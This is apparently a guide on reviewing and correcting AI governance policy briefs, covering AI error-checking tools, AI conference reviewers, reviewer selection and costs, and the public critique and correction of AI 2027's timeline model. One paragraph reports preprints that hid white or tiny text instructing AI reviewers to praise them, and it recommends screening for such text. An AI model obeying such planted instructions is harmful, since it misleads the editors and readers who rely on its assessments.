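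Choosing a tool is difficult because many developers release theirs without testing them on a shared set of references, and *CiteAudit* (2026) notes that most are proprietary. *CiteAudit* offers a public test set, on which its own system beat commercial and open-source rivals. *HALLMARK* scores many tools under one protocol, but it also comes from a team with its own tool. A comparison run by somebody without a product would be more convincing.

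### AI models that look for mistakes

Finding a mistake in an argument or a calculation is harder than looking up a title. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son et al., 2025) collected 83 published papers with 91 known errors, each serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best AI model tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them. Only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error, though some of the others may have been real mistakes that nobody had noticed. The models rarely found the same errors again when run repeatedly on the same paper.

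Models have improved a lot since then, and a study from later that year already had much better results. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi and colleagues (2025) built a checker on OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on papers from leading AI conferences and a journal. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263 (83.2%). Most of the mistakes were minor, and the checker proposed correct fixes for about three-quarters of them.

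The two percentages for correct alarms aren't directly comparable because Bianchi and colleagues asked experts whether each reported mistake was real, while Son and colleagues counted only matches with errors already on their list. Bianchi's team also limited their checker to objective mistakes, such as those in formulas, calculations, figures and tables. Their 83.2% is a good reason to take the checker's warnings seriously, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes the checker missed.

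The same kind of check can help with AI governance papers that contain data. A current model asked to compare every number in the text, charts and appendix of Tran and colleagues' paper should find the mismatches within minutes. Human reviewers often skip this work because it is tedious. Reviewers in the BMJ's trial also missed most of the planted errors, but that trial used different papers and kinds of error, so it doesn't show whether AI models do better than people.

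### AI reviewers at conferences

Conferences have tried using AI to improve human reviews and to write additional ones. The best-controlled trial took place at ICLR 2025. *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (Thakkar et al., 2025) describes a system that gave reviewers private feedback on more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews. It pointed out vague comments, possible misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. The system ran automated tests on its feedback and sent only feedback that passed.

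Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% updated their reviews, making them 80 words longer on average. Researchers who didn't know which version was which found the updated reviews more informative. Reviewers in the feedback group also had longer discussions with authors. The trial provides good evidence that AI can make human reviews clearer, but it didn't measure whether the reviewers caught more errors.

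The AAAI-26 conference gave every paper in its main track a clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day. The AI reviews included no scores or recommendations to accept or reject. In a survey, authors and committee members rated them above human reviews for technical accuracy and suggestions about the research.

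That is an impressive result, but a survey measures what people thought of the reviews, and a confident, detailed comment can seem accurate to an author who hasn't yet checked it. The organisers also built a test of whether the system could detect scientific weaknesses, and the system did much better than a simple AI-written review. Careful design matters, so pasting a paper into a chatbot and asking for a review will probably give worse results than AAAI's system did.

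Authors can also try to manipulate an AI reviewer. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found 17 arXiv preprints with instructions, hidden in white or tiny text, telling AI models to review them favourably. Anyone using AI to assess an outsider's paper should search the extracted text for such instructions.

Running the same model several times is also no substitute for asking several reviewers, because AI reviewers tend to agree with each other so much. Using models from different companies may help, but they could still miss some of the same errors.

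### What to give to an AI model and what to give to an expert

AI models are best at tasks where a person can quickly confirm the answer. A reader can confirm that two numbers disagree just by looking at both, but confirming that a liability rule would discourage investment could take a research project.

| Task | What an AI model can do | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Check that references exist | Search for every title and compare authors and dates | Look up each one that the tool flagged or couldn't read |
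| Check that a source supports a claim | Find the passage and quote it exactly | Read the surrounding text and decide, at least for the main claims |
| Check numbers | Compare text, tables and charts, and redo calculations | Confirm each mismatch and decide whether it affects the conclusion |
| Find missing evidence | Search for later rulings, amended laws and opposing studies | A specialist judges which omissions matter |
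| Judge a legal argument | List objections and possible counterexamples | A lawyer checks the authorities and weighs the objections |
| Judge a recommendation | Look for unstated assumptions | Someone who has drafted or enforced rules judges whether it would work |

AI tools will probably take on more of the checking, since today's models are much more capable than those in the 2025 studies. The main reason for caution about legal and policy work is that the error-detection studies and conference trials mostly used scientific and technical papers, so nobody knows how often a model would notice an overruled case or a misread definition in an article on AI law.

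An organisation can test its chosen tool by adding a fabricated reference, a misquotation, a wrong percentage and a repealed provision to a report it knows well, then counting how many of these errors the tool finds and how many false alarms it raises. One report is too small a test to give a reliable hit rate, but if the tool misses the repealed provision, the organisation knows to ask a lawyer to check legal references.

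## Setting up a review before publication

AI tools can check a brief's references and arithmetic, but an organisation still needs people to judge whether the argument holds. It has to choose these reviewers and decide what power they will have, preferably before it has a draft.

### Which documents need review

An organisation will soon run out of outside experts if it sends them everything, so it has to choose which documents they review. It can decide most cases by asking what would happen if somebody acted on a mistake in the document, and whether an ordinary reader could spot the mistake. A blog post about a court ruling can link to the ruling, so readers can check the post against it. A brief that asks a legislature to license AI developers needs outside review even if it is short, because officials may act on it and few of them can test its technical claims.

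| Document | Suggested minimum review |
|---|---|
| Commentary on the news | A colleague checks facts and references |
| Response to a government consultation | One outside specialist reads the main claim within two or three days |
| Brief or report that recommends a rule | An outside reviewer for each kind of claim, plus a critic of the proposal |
| Study with new data | A statistician reads the plan before the team collects data, then checks the data and code |

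Writing the rule down helps, because managers will otherwise be tempted to skip the review when a document is late or its author is senior.

### How many reviewers, and from which fields

A reliable average score would take about six reviewers, but an organisation reviewing its own brief mostly needs comments, which two or three people can provide if they have different expertise. The editor can list the claims the recommendation depends on, mark each one as legal, technical, predictive or a value judgement, and find someone to review each kind.

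A reviewer who understands a paper's methods may not know enough about its subject to spot problems with the data. Credit Slips' *It’s Time to Get Rid of Law Reviews* (2025), a post on a blog about credit and bankruptcy, gives the example of a paper on trading in bankruptcy claims. An economist could approve its statistics without knowing that most of these trades never appear in the register that supplied the data. The post uses this example to argue against peer review, but it better supports adding a bankruptcy lawyer as a reviewer.

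At least one reviewer should disagree with the paper's recommendation. Authors tend to suggest reviewers who share their assumptions, and those reviewers may not notice that an assumption needs defending.

### Whether to name authors and reviewers

Hiding authors' names takes almost no effort, yet 86% of the student editors surveyed in *Fixing Law Reviews* by Friedman (2018) said their journal never did it. *Beyond the Metatheoretical* by Higdon describes another survey, in which every respondent from a top-25 law review admitted that an author's school influenced them. Higdon also argues that people rely more on such shortcuts under time pressure, which is a reason to hide names when the deadline is short. Reviewers in a small field will often guess who wrote a brief anyway, so hiding names helps most with new authors.

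A junior researcher may be afraid to criticise someone who could later assess their grant application, so it is worth copying the InterAcademy Council's rule of printing reviewers' names but leaving their comments unattributed. If a reviewer wants full anonymity, the organisation can still disclose the reviewer's field and any ties to the authors or their funder.

### Whether to pay reviewers and publish their reports

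Academics get some professional credit for refereeing, but former regulators and practising lawyers usually get none. Paying these reviewers makes it easier to recruit them and to insist on a deadline. The organisation should agree the fee in advance and pay the same amount whatever the reviewer concludes, since a reviewer who hopes for more work may otherwise be lenient.

Publishing the reports lets readers see which claims the reviewers examined. The Unjournal's *Open, reliable, and useful evaluation* argues that evaluators may explain their reasoning more fully when they know the public will read it. They may also soften their criticism, especially if they have to sign. An organisation that doesn't want to publish full reports can print a page listing the main objections and the changes the author made or refused to make.

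### Who decides when reviewers disagree

One person should decide whether to publish, and it shouldn't be the author or whoever raised the money for the project. A majority vote would be a mistake because it could overrule the only reviewer with the relevant expertise. For example, two non-lawyers could outvote a lawyer who points out that a statute has been repealed.

The right response to a disagreement depends on its subject. If it is about a fact or a law, the editor should hold the brief until somebody has checked the point. If it is about a forecast, the author can give both estimates and explain why they differ. If it is about values, the author should keep the recommendation and state the objection fairly.

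The editor also needs an option between accepting and rejecting. Faculty-edited journals often tell an author which changes would make a paper acceptable. Friedman notes that law reviews almost never do this, partly because each year's student board wants to choose its own articles, and suggests that a new board should honour the previous board's offer to accept a paper if those changes are made.

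### Paid public evaluation: The Unjournal

The Unjournal is a nonprofit, started in 2022, that pays experts to evaluate research and publishes their evaluations. Unlike a journal, it doesn't accept or reject papers. Its subjects include the social impact of AI, according to *How to get involved*.

1. The Unjournal selects a paper and looks for evaluators with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest, starting with people who have joined its pool.
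2. Each evaluator writes a referee report. The *Guidelines for evaluators* ask them to identify the paper's main claims and assess whether they are valid.
3. Evaluators fill in a form with numerical ratings, including what tier of journal the paper deserves.
4. The authors can respond, and a manager writes a summary.
5. The Unjournal publishes the whole package. Each evaluation gets a permanent identifier, and evaluators choose whether to sign.

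The Unjournal's *For prospective evaluators* lists pay of $200 to $400 per evaluation, including a $100 bonus for promptness, which is half of a first-time evaluator's fee. The target average, including prizes, was $450 until August 2025, when The Unjournal lowered it to $350 because of funding concerns. At that average, three evaluations would cost about $1,050, plus the manager's time.

The Unjournal reports that its work has contributed to methods and funding decisions at GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. This is encouraging, but the claim comes from a post in which The Unjournal also argues for more funding, and it doesn't show how often evaluators find serious errors.

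An AI governance institute could copy most of this process by posting a draft, marked as a draft, while evaluators read it. Journal tiers mean little for a policy brief, so the institute would need other rating scales, such as how well the evidence supports the main recommendation. It should also avoid ranking its briefs by score, since the average of two reviewers' ratings is only moderately reliable.

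### A public draft: the California report

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, and asked three academics and policy experts to lead a report on what the state should do instead. Their group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024), announced that December that it would take comments on a draft and finish the report by summer 2025.

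Outside experts read a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) before it was published, and the report names 24 of them. The draft came out on 18 March 2025 with an online comment form that closed three weeks later. More than 60 submissions arrived, at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. The final version came out on 17 June, 13 weeks after the draft, and includes a section on what commenters said and what changed.

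Some of the changes were substantial:

- The section on transparency now acknowledges that companies may challenge mandatory disclosure under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. It also covers whistleblowers who aren't employees.
- The section on reporting harmful incidents puts more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition, so that a flood of minor reports doesn't hide the serious ones.
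- The section on which developers to regulate is more critical of relying only on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Commenters had disagreed about this. Some thought compute thresholds necessary and others wanted a stronger rejection, though all who discussed them saw significant flaws.

Bommasani and colleagues also summarise criticisms they didn't accept, which is more than most think tanks do. However, they attribute the revisions jointly to feedback, further review and the pace of change in AI, so readers can't tell which changes came from the comments. The group had promised not to publish individual responses, but some commenters published their own, including *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025). Readers can compare at least those with the final text.

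The form had questions about what readers found valuable and how Californians could benefit from AI, but none asking them to identify a false statement. An organisation copying this model should ask readers for the page, the claim, the problem with it and their evidence.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes SB 53 as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations, and Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. This influence doesn't show that public comment made the report more accurate, since legislators were always likely to pay attention to a report commissioned by the governor.

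A small institute that posts a draft for public comment may get no comments. The science journal Nature once invited authors to post submitted papers for open comment, but Techdirt's *Nature Shuts Down Open Wikipedia-Like Peer Review* reports that few authors were interested and the papers drew little discussion. It is safer to commission two or three reviews and treat public comments as a bonus.

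### Expert referees for law reviews

In 2009, a group of student-edited law reviews set up the Peer Reviewed Scholarship Marketplace, which found specialists to review manuscripts submitted by authors. Student editors then used the reviews to decide whether to offer to publish. TaxProf Blog's *Peer Reviewed Scholarship Marketplace* (2009) lists four members: the South Carolina, Stanford and Wake Forest law reviews and the Mississippi Law Journal. It is unclear whether the Marketplace still arranges reviews, so a journal shouldn't rely on it.

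Sharing referees makes sense when an author submits the same article to dozens of journals, but it works only if the journals trust the reports. Axios Review, a similar service for scientific papers, started in 2013 and closed in 2017. Its founder said in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Wither Portable Peer Review* (2017) that journals put about half of the manuscripts it referred through another round of review. Too few authors used the service to keep it going.

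Several law reviews instead arrange their own experts for articles that reach the last stage:

- Stanford's student editors were already doing this in 2010, according to Leiter Reports' *Peer Review, ExpressO, and the Law Review Submission Process* (2010). They often asked scholars cited in the article, many of whom replied quickly. The method is convenient, but an author chooses whom to cite. Stanford Law Review's *Article Submissions (Closed)* still promises informal peer reviews for finalists and leaves the decision to the students.
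- Harvard Law Review's *Print & Forum Submissions* describes faculty review and a vote of the whole editorial board before any acceptance. Harvard won't skip a stage when another journal has made an offer, so it recommends that authors submit only to Harvard for at least two weeks.
- Northwestern University Law Review has sent finalists to peer reviewers since volume 112, when time allows. For volume 117 it had a board of 21 scholars, each of whom agreed to review up to two articles a year anonymously.
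- The University of Chicago Law Review consults experts occasionally.

Northwestern reports that peer review has improved its selection and helps it check whether articles are original, but none of these journals has published a comparison of articles chosen with and without experts. All 21 members of Northwestern's board were chosen for their expertise in law, so an article that depends on how AI models behave would need a reviewer from outside the board.

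Expert review doesn't have to be slow. Northwestern's annual empirical issue offers authors both peer review and a faster publication schedule, according to its call for papers in Legal History Blog's *CFP* (2025).

### Conferences and journals that take policy arguments

An organisation can also have a conference review its work. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, opened a track for position papers in 2024 and asks reviewers to judge how well a paper supports its position, whether or not they agree with it. Two other conferences, FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency in computing) and AIES (AI, ethics and society), accept work from law, philosophy and social science as well as computer science.

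All three hide authors' names from reviewers and otherwise work much as NeurIPS does. For ICML 2025, authors submitted around the end of January, received decisions at the start of May and presented in July. Submission is free, but someone usually has to pay to register for the conference.

Good policy work does pass peer review. Bommasani and colleagues cite an ICML 2024 paper on the risks and benefits of releasing AI models openly and a four-page argument in *Science* for managing extreme AI risks. Acceptance at a peer-reviewed venue also satisfies arXiv's rule on position papers.

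ICML allows about eight pages of main text, so an institute with a 40-page brief would have to submit a condensed version, and the reviewers would not see the rest. If the institute then publishes the full brief, it should say which part the conference reviewed. Journals such as *Regulation & Governance* have room for longer arguments but usually take longer to decide.

### Objections and replies

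The most common objection is delay, which *Law Review vs. Peer Review* (The Faculty Lounge, 2017) raises against peer-reviewed journals. Journal review, even at California's 13 weeks, would often take too long for a brief about a bill already before a legislature. Delay is less of a problem with commissioned review, because the organisation sets the deadline and can pay for promptness. If a consultation closes before the reviewers can finish, the organisation can submit the brief labelled as unreviewed and send a correction later if needed.

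Qualified reviewers are also scarce. Credit Slips' *What Are Law Reviews Good For?* (2025) says there is "no chance" that American law schools will free up enough faculty time for a full peer-review system. That is probably right if every submission needs a referee. But Northwestern's 21 reviewers could together handle 42 reviews a year, enough for two on each of 21 finalists. The same post mentions a bankruptcy journal that sustains peer review with help from the judges who run it, and AI governance could similarly draw on former regulators. Conferences and The Unjournal compete for the same specialists, so neither solves the shortage.

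In a small field, reviewers know and sometimes fund each other. *The Law Review Project* (2018) warns that peer reviewers have entrenched personal and professional interests in their field. Eleven of the California panel's 24 named reviewers had posts at UC Berkeley or Stanford, where two of the three co-leads worked. In AI governance, an author and a reviewer at different institutes may also depend on the same foundation. Editors should ask about such ties and disclose the answers. They can also look for reviewers outside the field. Someone who has spent years licensing medicines or nuclear plants knows how licensing goes wrong and may never have had a grant from an AI funder, but will need a short briefing on the technology.

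The hardest objection to answer is that reviewers may suppress unpopular ideas. *It's Time to Get Rid of Law Reviews* calls peer review "utterly unsuited" to scholarship about what the law should be, because reviewers will reject conclusions they oppose. An *Editors Note* from a law and society journal concedes that new arguments can have more trouble passing review. ICML's instruction that reviewers set aside whether they agree with a paper should help, though they may not always manage it. The Unjournal can't block a paper, but a low public score could discourage an author with an unusual idea. Well-funded groups can submit more public comments, so an editor should answer each argument once, however many people made it.

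For an organisation reviewing its own work, the best protection is to let reviewers demand corrections of fact but not changes of opinion.

### An example: a brief on licensing large AI models

Suppose an institute has a 40-page brief proposing that developers be required to get a license from a US federal agency before training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The editor recruits three outside reviewers and sends each the brief, its main sources and a list of questions. The hours, rates and dates below are assumptions.

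The lawyer has eight hours and a deadline of day 10:

- Does any existing statute allow an agency to require this licence, or would Congress have to pass a new one?
- Could a developer challenge the licence as a restriction on speech?
- Who needs a licence when one company modifies another's model?
- Who determines whether a developer is covered? Bommasani and colleagues warn that a rule may have little effect if companies decide this for themselves, as happened in New York.
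- How would a rejected applicant appeal?

The technical reviewer also has eight hours and the same deadline:

- What danger is the threshold meant to detect, and how well does training compute predict it?
- How soon could better algorithms produce an equally capable model below the threshold?
- Does the count include computation used to generate training data, or to run the model after training?
- Could anyone outside the company verify the figure?
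- Can the developer know in time whether it needs a licence?

A developer can estimate compute before training a model but can test the model's capabilities only after building it. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute works best as a first filter. The brief might therefore propose requiring developers above the compute threshold to register before training, and to get a licence before release if tests show dangerous capabilities.

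The critic should be someone who has argued publicly against licensing and doesn't work for a company that would need a licence. The critic has six hours, also by day 10:

- Does the brief present the case against licensing in a form you would accept?
- Could existing law do the job? The AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* argued that in many areas it could.
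- Would the cost of a licence protect large developers from smaller rivals?
- What evidence has the brief left out?
- What would show, after five years, that licensing had failed?

On day 12, the editor sends the author a single list of points, with duplicates removed. The author returns a revised brief and a reply to each point by day 17. The reviewers check the changes by day 20, and the editor decides on day 21.

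| Person | Assumed hours | Assumed hourly rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 8, plus 2 for the revision | $100 | $1,000 |
| Technical reviewer | 8, plus 2 for the revision | $100 | $1,000 |
| Critic | 6, plus 1 for the revision | $100 | $700 |
| Editor | 12 | $60 | $720 |
| Author, revising | 20 | $60 | $1,200 |
| Total | 59 | | $4,620 |

If the brief took one researcher three months (480 hours at $60, or $28,800), the review adds 16% to the cost. The Unjournal's *ACX/LTFF grant proposal (as submitted, successful)* suggested $250 for five hours of reviewing, which would cut the reviewers' fees from $2,700 to $1,350. A commercial law firm would charge far more than $100 an hour, so the lawyer will probably have to be an academic or someone willing to work at a discount.

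The reviewers are likely to disagree. The lawyer may want a fixed number in the statute so that developers know whether it applies to them, while the technical reviewer expects any number to go out of date quickly. The editor could point the author to the EU's AI Act, which sets a default of 10²⁵ operations but lets the regulator consider other criteria. The author could then propose a fixed starting figure and give the agency power to change both the number and the measure.

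If the lawyer finds that the agency has no power to issue licences, the brief has to wait until the author corrects it. If the critic still thinks on day 21 that licensing is a bad idea, the institute can publish the brief with a paragraph from the critic explaining why.

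## Criticising and correcting work after publication

Even a well-reviewed brief can contain mistakes, and new evidence can make a brief outdated even if it was right when it came out. Post-publication review can address both problems. Anyone can take part, including people an editor would not have thought to ask, and other readers can see the objections and judge the replies. This kind of review is especially useful for predictions, because nobody can check a forecast against events that haven't happened yet.

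The weakness of post-publication criticism is that nobody has to do it. Critics mostly write about famous work, so an obscure report may get no criticism. Readers then can't tell whether experts examined the report and found nothing wrong or never read it.

### AI 2027 and its early readers

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might become superhuman during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher and Scott Alexander is a blogger. Their group, the AI Futures Project, published the scenario on its own website on 3 April 2025, without peer review. According to the group's round-up of reactions, it had almost a million visitors in the first few weeks. Vice President JD Vance told The New York Times that he had read it, according to the newsletter Faster, Please!

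Before publication, the authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a scenario, and got feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work. They also published their research and code, and offered to pay people who found errors. But someone who comments on a draft scenario may never look at the code behind it.

### How the timeline model worked

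One of the supplements forecast when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two models used time horizons, a measure from METR, which tests AI systems. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person an hour.

The model started with a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. In one version, which got about 45% of the weight, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The second took 4.05 months, the third about 3.6, and so on. The time needed for n doublings is therefore:

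4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

Ten doublings take 29 months instead of the 45 they would take at a constant rate, and 20 take 40 months instead of 90. As the number of doublings grows, the total approaches but never exceeds 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in under four years. The model's assumption that better AI would speed up AI research shortened the forecast further.

### titotal's objections

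In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, which made five main objections to the timeline model.

The curve reaches infinity at 45 months whatever the starting point, because that limit depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction. Peter Johnson, a commenter on Reddit, had already cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave a median arrival date of 2035. The model also included no uncertainty in the 10%, although it was one of the most influential numbers.

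The model didn't fit the past. When titotal ran it backwards to 2022, it gave a research speed of about 0.6, where 1 was supposed to mean no help from AI. This implied that progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had put the speed-up from AI at only 3% to 30%.

The code did not use a calculation shown in the write-up. The authors preferred their second model, which began by estimating when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, with an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027. But the code used ranges that the forecasters had chosen themselves, and co-author Eli Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

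A graph on the website didn't come from the model. Its caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, whereas the model used 10%. Lifland confirmed that the graph was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast. Alexander and Kokotajlo had compared new AI results with the graph's curve and presented the results as weak evidence for their prediction.

**Very different curves fit the same data.** METR had only 11 data points. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three parameters, and could hardly tell the fits apart. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

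### The reply and the corrections

Lifland answered titotal's critique in a comment the same day. The AI Futures Project's full reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, gives the authors' views as of early December 2025.

They accepted that the poor fit to the past came largely from a bug. Lifland estimated that AI was speeding up research by a factor of 1.1 at the start and would speed it up by 8.5 once a superhuman coder existed. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of these numbers:

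√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

Lifland had meant to average only the extra speed and then add the 1 back:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

The code therefore had AI speeding up research much too early. Fixing this bug alone delayed the simpler model's median (the date by which it gave a 50% chance of a superhuman coder) by nine months. Fixing everything that titotal and Johnson had found, along with a few smaller problems, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

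The authors paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. They added a disclaimer that the forecast relies heavily on intuition, clarified how they had used RE-Bench, and published a revised graph. While preparing the reply, they found a bug in the original graph that titotal had missed. They maintain that the original graph understated their case, because the new AI results would have looked even better against the model's real central forecast.

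They still defend a curve that reaches infinity. An AI that was better than human programmers at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so if such an AI is possible, growth must eventually become faster than exponential. This is a good argument about the distant end of the curve but gives little support for a 10% reduction starting at 15 minutes. Lifland concedes that, by his own intuitions, the curve rises too aggressively at short horizons. The authors reasonably reply to the nanosecond test that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time.

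The deepest disagreement is over whether such a model is worth publishing. titotal objects to people making life decisions based on "shoddy toy models". The authors answer that people have to plan around some guess about AI, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts titotal's technical points but also disputes his conclusion. A referee couldn't have settled this disagreement, but readers can use the published exchange to decide how much to rely on the forecast.

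### How the forecasts have changed

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts by date. The table shows their median forecasts for when AI will be able to match or beat the best people at almost every kind of mental work, a later milestone than the superhuman coder.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
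|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland attributes his July change partly to corrections to the model. In 2026 the forecasts moved the other way. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

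The main reason was a METR estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They say their model was wrong and ask readers to point out mistakes in the new analysis.

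The return to 2027 doesn't vindicate the 2025 model, since the bugs were real and the new forecast rests on different evidence. The critique didn't prove that 2027 was too early either, because titotal criticised the reasoning and deliberately offered no date of his own.

The authors also compare the scenario with what has happened since, which no referee could have done in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at roughly 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. An outside grader would be more convincing, because the authors are marking their own work and the choice of method affects the result. An outside judge will decide one of their bets, a $100 wager with Diego Basch, who wins if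 no superhuman coder exists by the end of 2028.

### What the exchange caught and what it cost

Ordinary referees could easily have missed the bug and the unused RE-Bench curve, because finding them meant comparing the write-up with about 300 lines of code. Even in papers without code, the BMJ's reviewers found less than a third of the major errors deliberately inserted to test them. An editor would also have been unlikely to choose titotal as a referee, since he says he is no expert on AI.

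A good referee would probably have asked for the equation, a range around the 10%, and a plot of the model against past data. The authors say testing the model against past data would have led them to the bug. A technical reviewer with a few days and access to the code could therefore have caught the most important error before publication.

The critique appeared 11 weeks after the scenario, by which time most early readers had seen the uncorrected forecast, and the full reply came more than five months after that. titotal wrote the critique in his spare time, and it was almost as long as the write-up it criticised. He had left the scenario alone at first and took it on because it "just keeps spreading", so the same bug would probably have gone uncorrected in a less popular forecast.

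titotal made a mistake too. He accused the authors of leaving a parameter out of a summary table, then found that it was in another table and apologised. He had shown Lifland a draft, shared his code and warned readers that blog posts contain errors. Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, praises this way of working, and other critics would do well to copy it.

Publishing corrections also brought the authors bad press. The AI Futures Project complains that the Guardian and several other outlets compared the authors' new median with their original most likely year, 2027. The authors' medians were already later than 2027 when they published the scenario, so the comparison made the change look bigger than it was. Marcus reports in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry about having been misled.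 If people treat every revision as an admission of bad faith, other forecasters will be less willing to publish revisions.

### Academic reviews of think tank reports

Education researchers review published reports more systematically. In March 2006, Arizona State University and the University of Colorado launched the Think Tank Review Project, which the National Education Policy Center at Colorado now runs. Olson (2006) reported in *Project to Vet Think Tanks’ Work With Eye Out for Ideological Bias* that the project promised expert reviews within two weeks of a report's release.

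The National Education Policy Center picks influential reports on education policy that haven't had formal peer review and commissions independent scholars to assess them. The reviewers judge whether a report's assumptions, methods, findings and recommendations are defensible, and they write for policymakers and reporters, according to the center's *NEPC Reviews* page. The project had published 59 critiques by September 2010, when Education Week (2010) called it "possibly the only effort of its kind". Common faults in the reports included confusing correlation with causation, citing research selectively and overstating conclusions.

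Critics question the project's independence. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Project to vet education reports for bias* (2006) reported that the project's money came from the Great Lakes Center, which a teachers' union had founded, and that its first three reviews all criticised reports from conservative think tanks. A National Education Policy Center (2017) press release disclosed that Great Lakes was still a funder. Three reviews are too few to show bias, and a funder's politics don't make a criticism wrong. But the National Education Policy Center decides which reports are influential enough to review, and that choice could be unfair to one side even if every review was accurate.

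Three staff members at the think tanks, including one from a centre-left organisation, told Education Week that the reviews combined valid observations with conclusions so flawed as to be "nonsensical". They had an interest in saying so, but the complaint didn't come only from conservatives.

Even a good review has no effect on people who don't look for it. In a Utah Supreme Court case about school vouchers, supporters of the programme filed a brief citing 12 sources that hadn't been peer reviewed. The National Education Policy Center's *NEPC’s Review Project and Utah’s Voucher Litigation* notes that NEPC reviewers had already found significant flaws in six of them. The journal Education Review has carried NEPC's reviews in a monthly feature since January 2025, according to its *Think Tank Reviews*. This may help more people find them.

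Nothing quite like this seems to exist for AI policy. The Unjournal evaluates some research on AI's social impact, but it doesn't specialise in think tank reports or promise a response within two weeks. A similar project for AI policy could avoid much of the criticism by publishing its rule for choosing reports and taking money from funders who disagree with each other about regulation. It could also review a few reports at random, so that no organisation could count on its reports not being reviewed.

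### Replies in law reviews

Some law reviews publish short responses to their own articles, often in an online companion such as the Harvard Law Review Forum. A specialist's response can supply the expert judgement that student editors lack. But editors often choose whom to invite, and the article itself normally stays unchanged, so someone who downloads only the article won't see the objection. Replies also appear outside the journal, as Hernandez Delgado's preprint response to *Law-Following AI* did, so it is worth searching for an article's title elsewhere.

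### Paying people to find errors

A bounty gives people a reason to check work they would otherwise ignore. The AI Futures Project got good value for its $1,000, since the corrections moved one model's median by more than two years. But $500 is poor pay for the time titotal must have spent. The scenario's popularity had already motivated him, so a bounty on an obscure report might attract nobody.

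The ERROR programme, which the University of Bern launched in 2024, recruits specialists directly and pays each up to 1,000 Swiss francs to check an influential published paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs depending on how serious the errors are. Authors must agree to the check. They get 250 francs for cooperating and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

By May 2024, ERROR's organisers had sent almost 60 invitations, and 13 sets of authors had agreed to have their work checked. The one completed review had found minor errors. One review is too few to show how common serious errors are, and authors who suspect a problem are probably the least likely to agree. An AI governance institute could avoid this bias in its own work by requiring its authors to take part. It should pay reviewers a basic fee for checking, as ERROR does, because a reviewer paid only for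 finding errors may exaggerate small ones.

### A working correction policy

An organisation needs a way to act on the errors people report. Its corrections policy can fit on one page, and every publication can link to it.

Each paper should have a dated change log that gives the old text, the new text, the reason for the change and its effect on the conclusions. For the bug in *AI 2027*, the entry would record that the code exaggerated how early AI would speed up research, that the fix moved the simpler model's median by nine months, and that titotal reported the problem. The log should separate corrections from updates, because a forecaster who changes a date in response to new evidence hasn't necessarily made a mistake. *AI 2027* handled this badly in June 2025, when a new version of the model went on the website without an announcement, and Lifland apologised. It did better that November,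 when it dated a clarification. Old versions should stay available so that readers can check what an earlier citation referred to.

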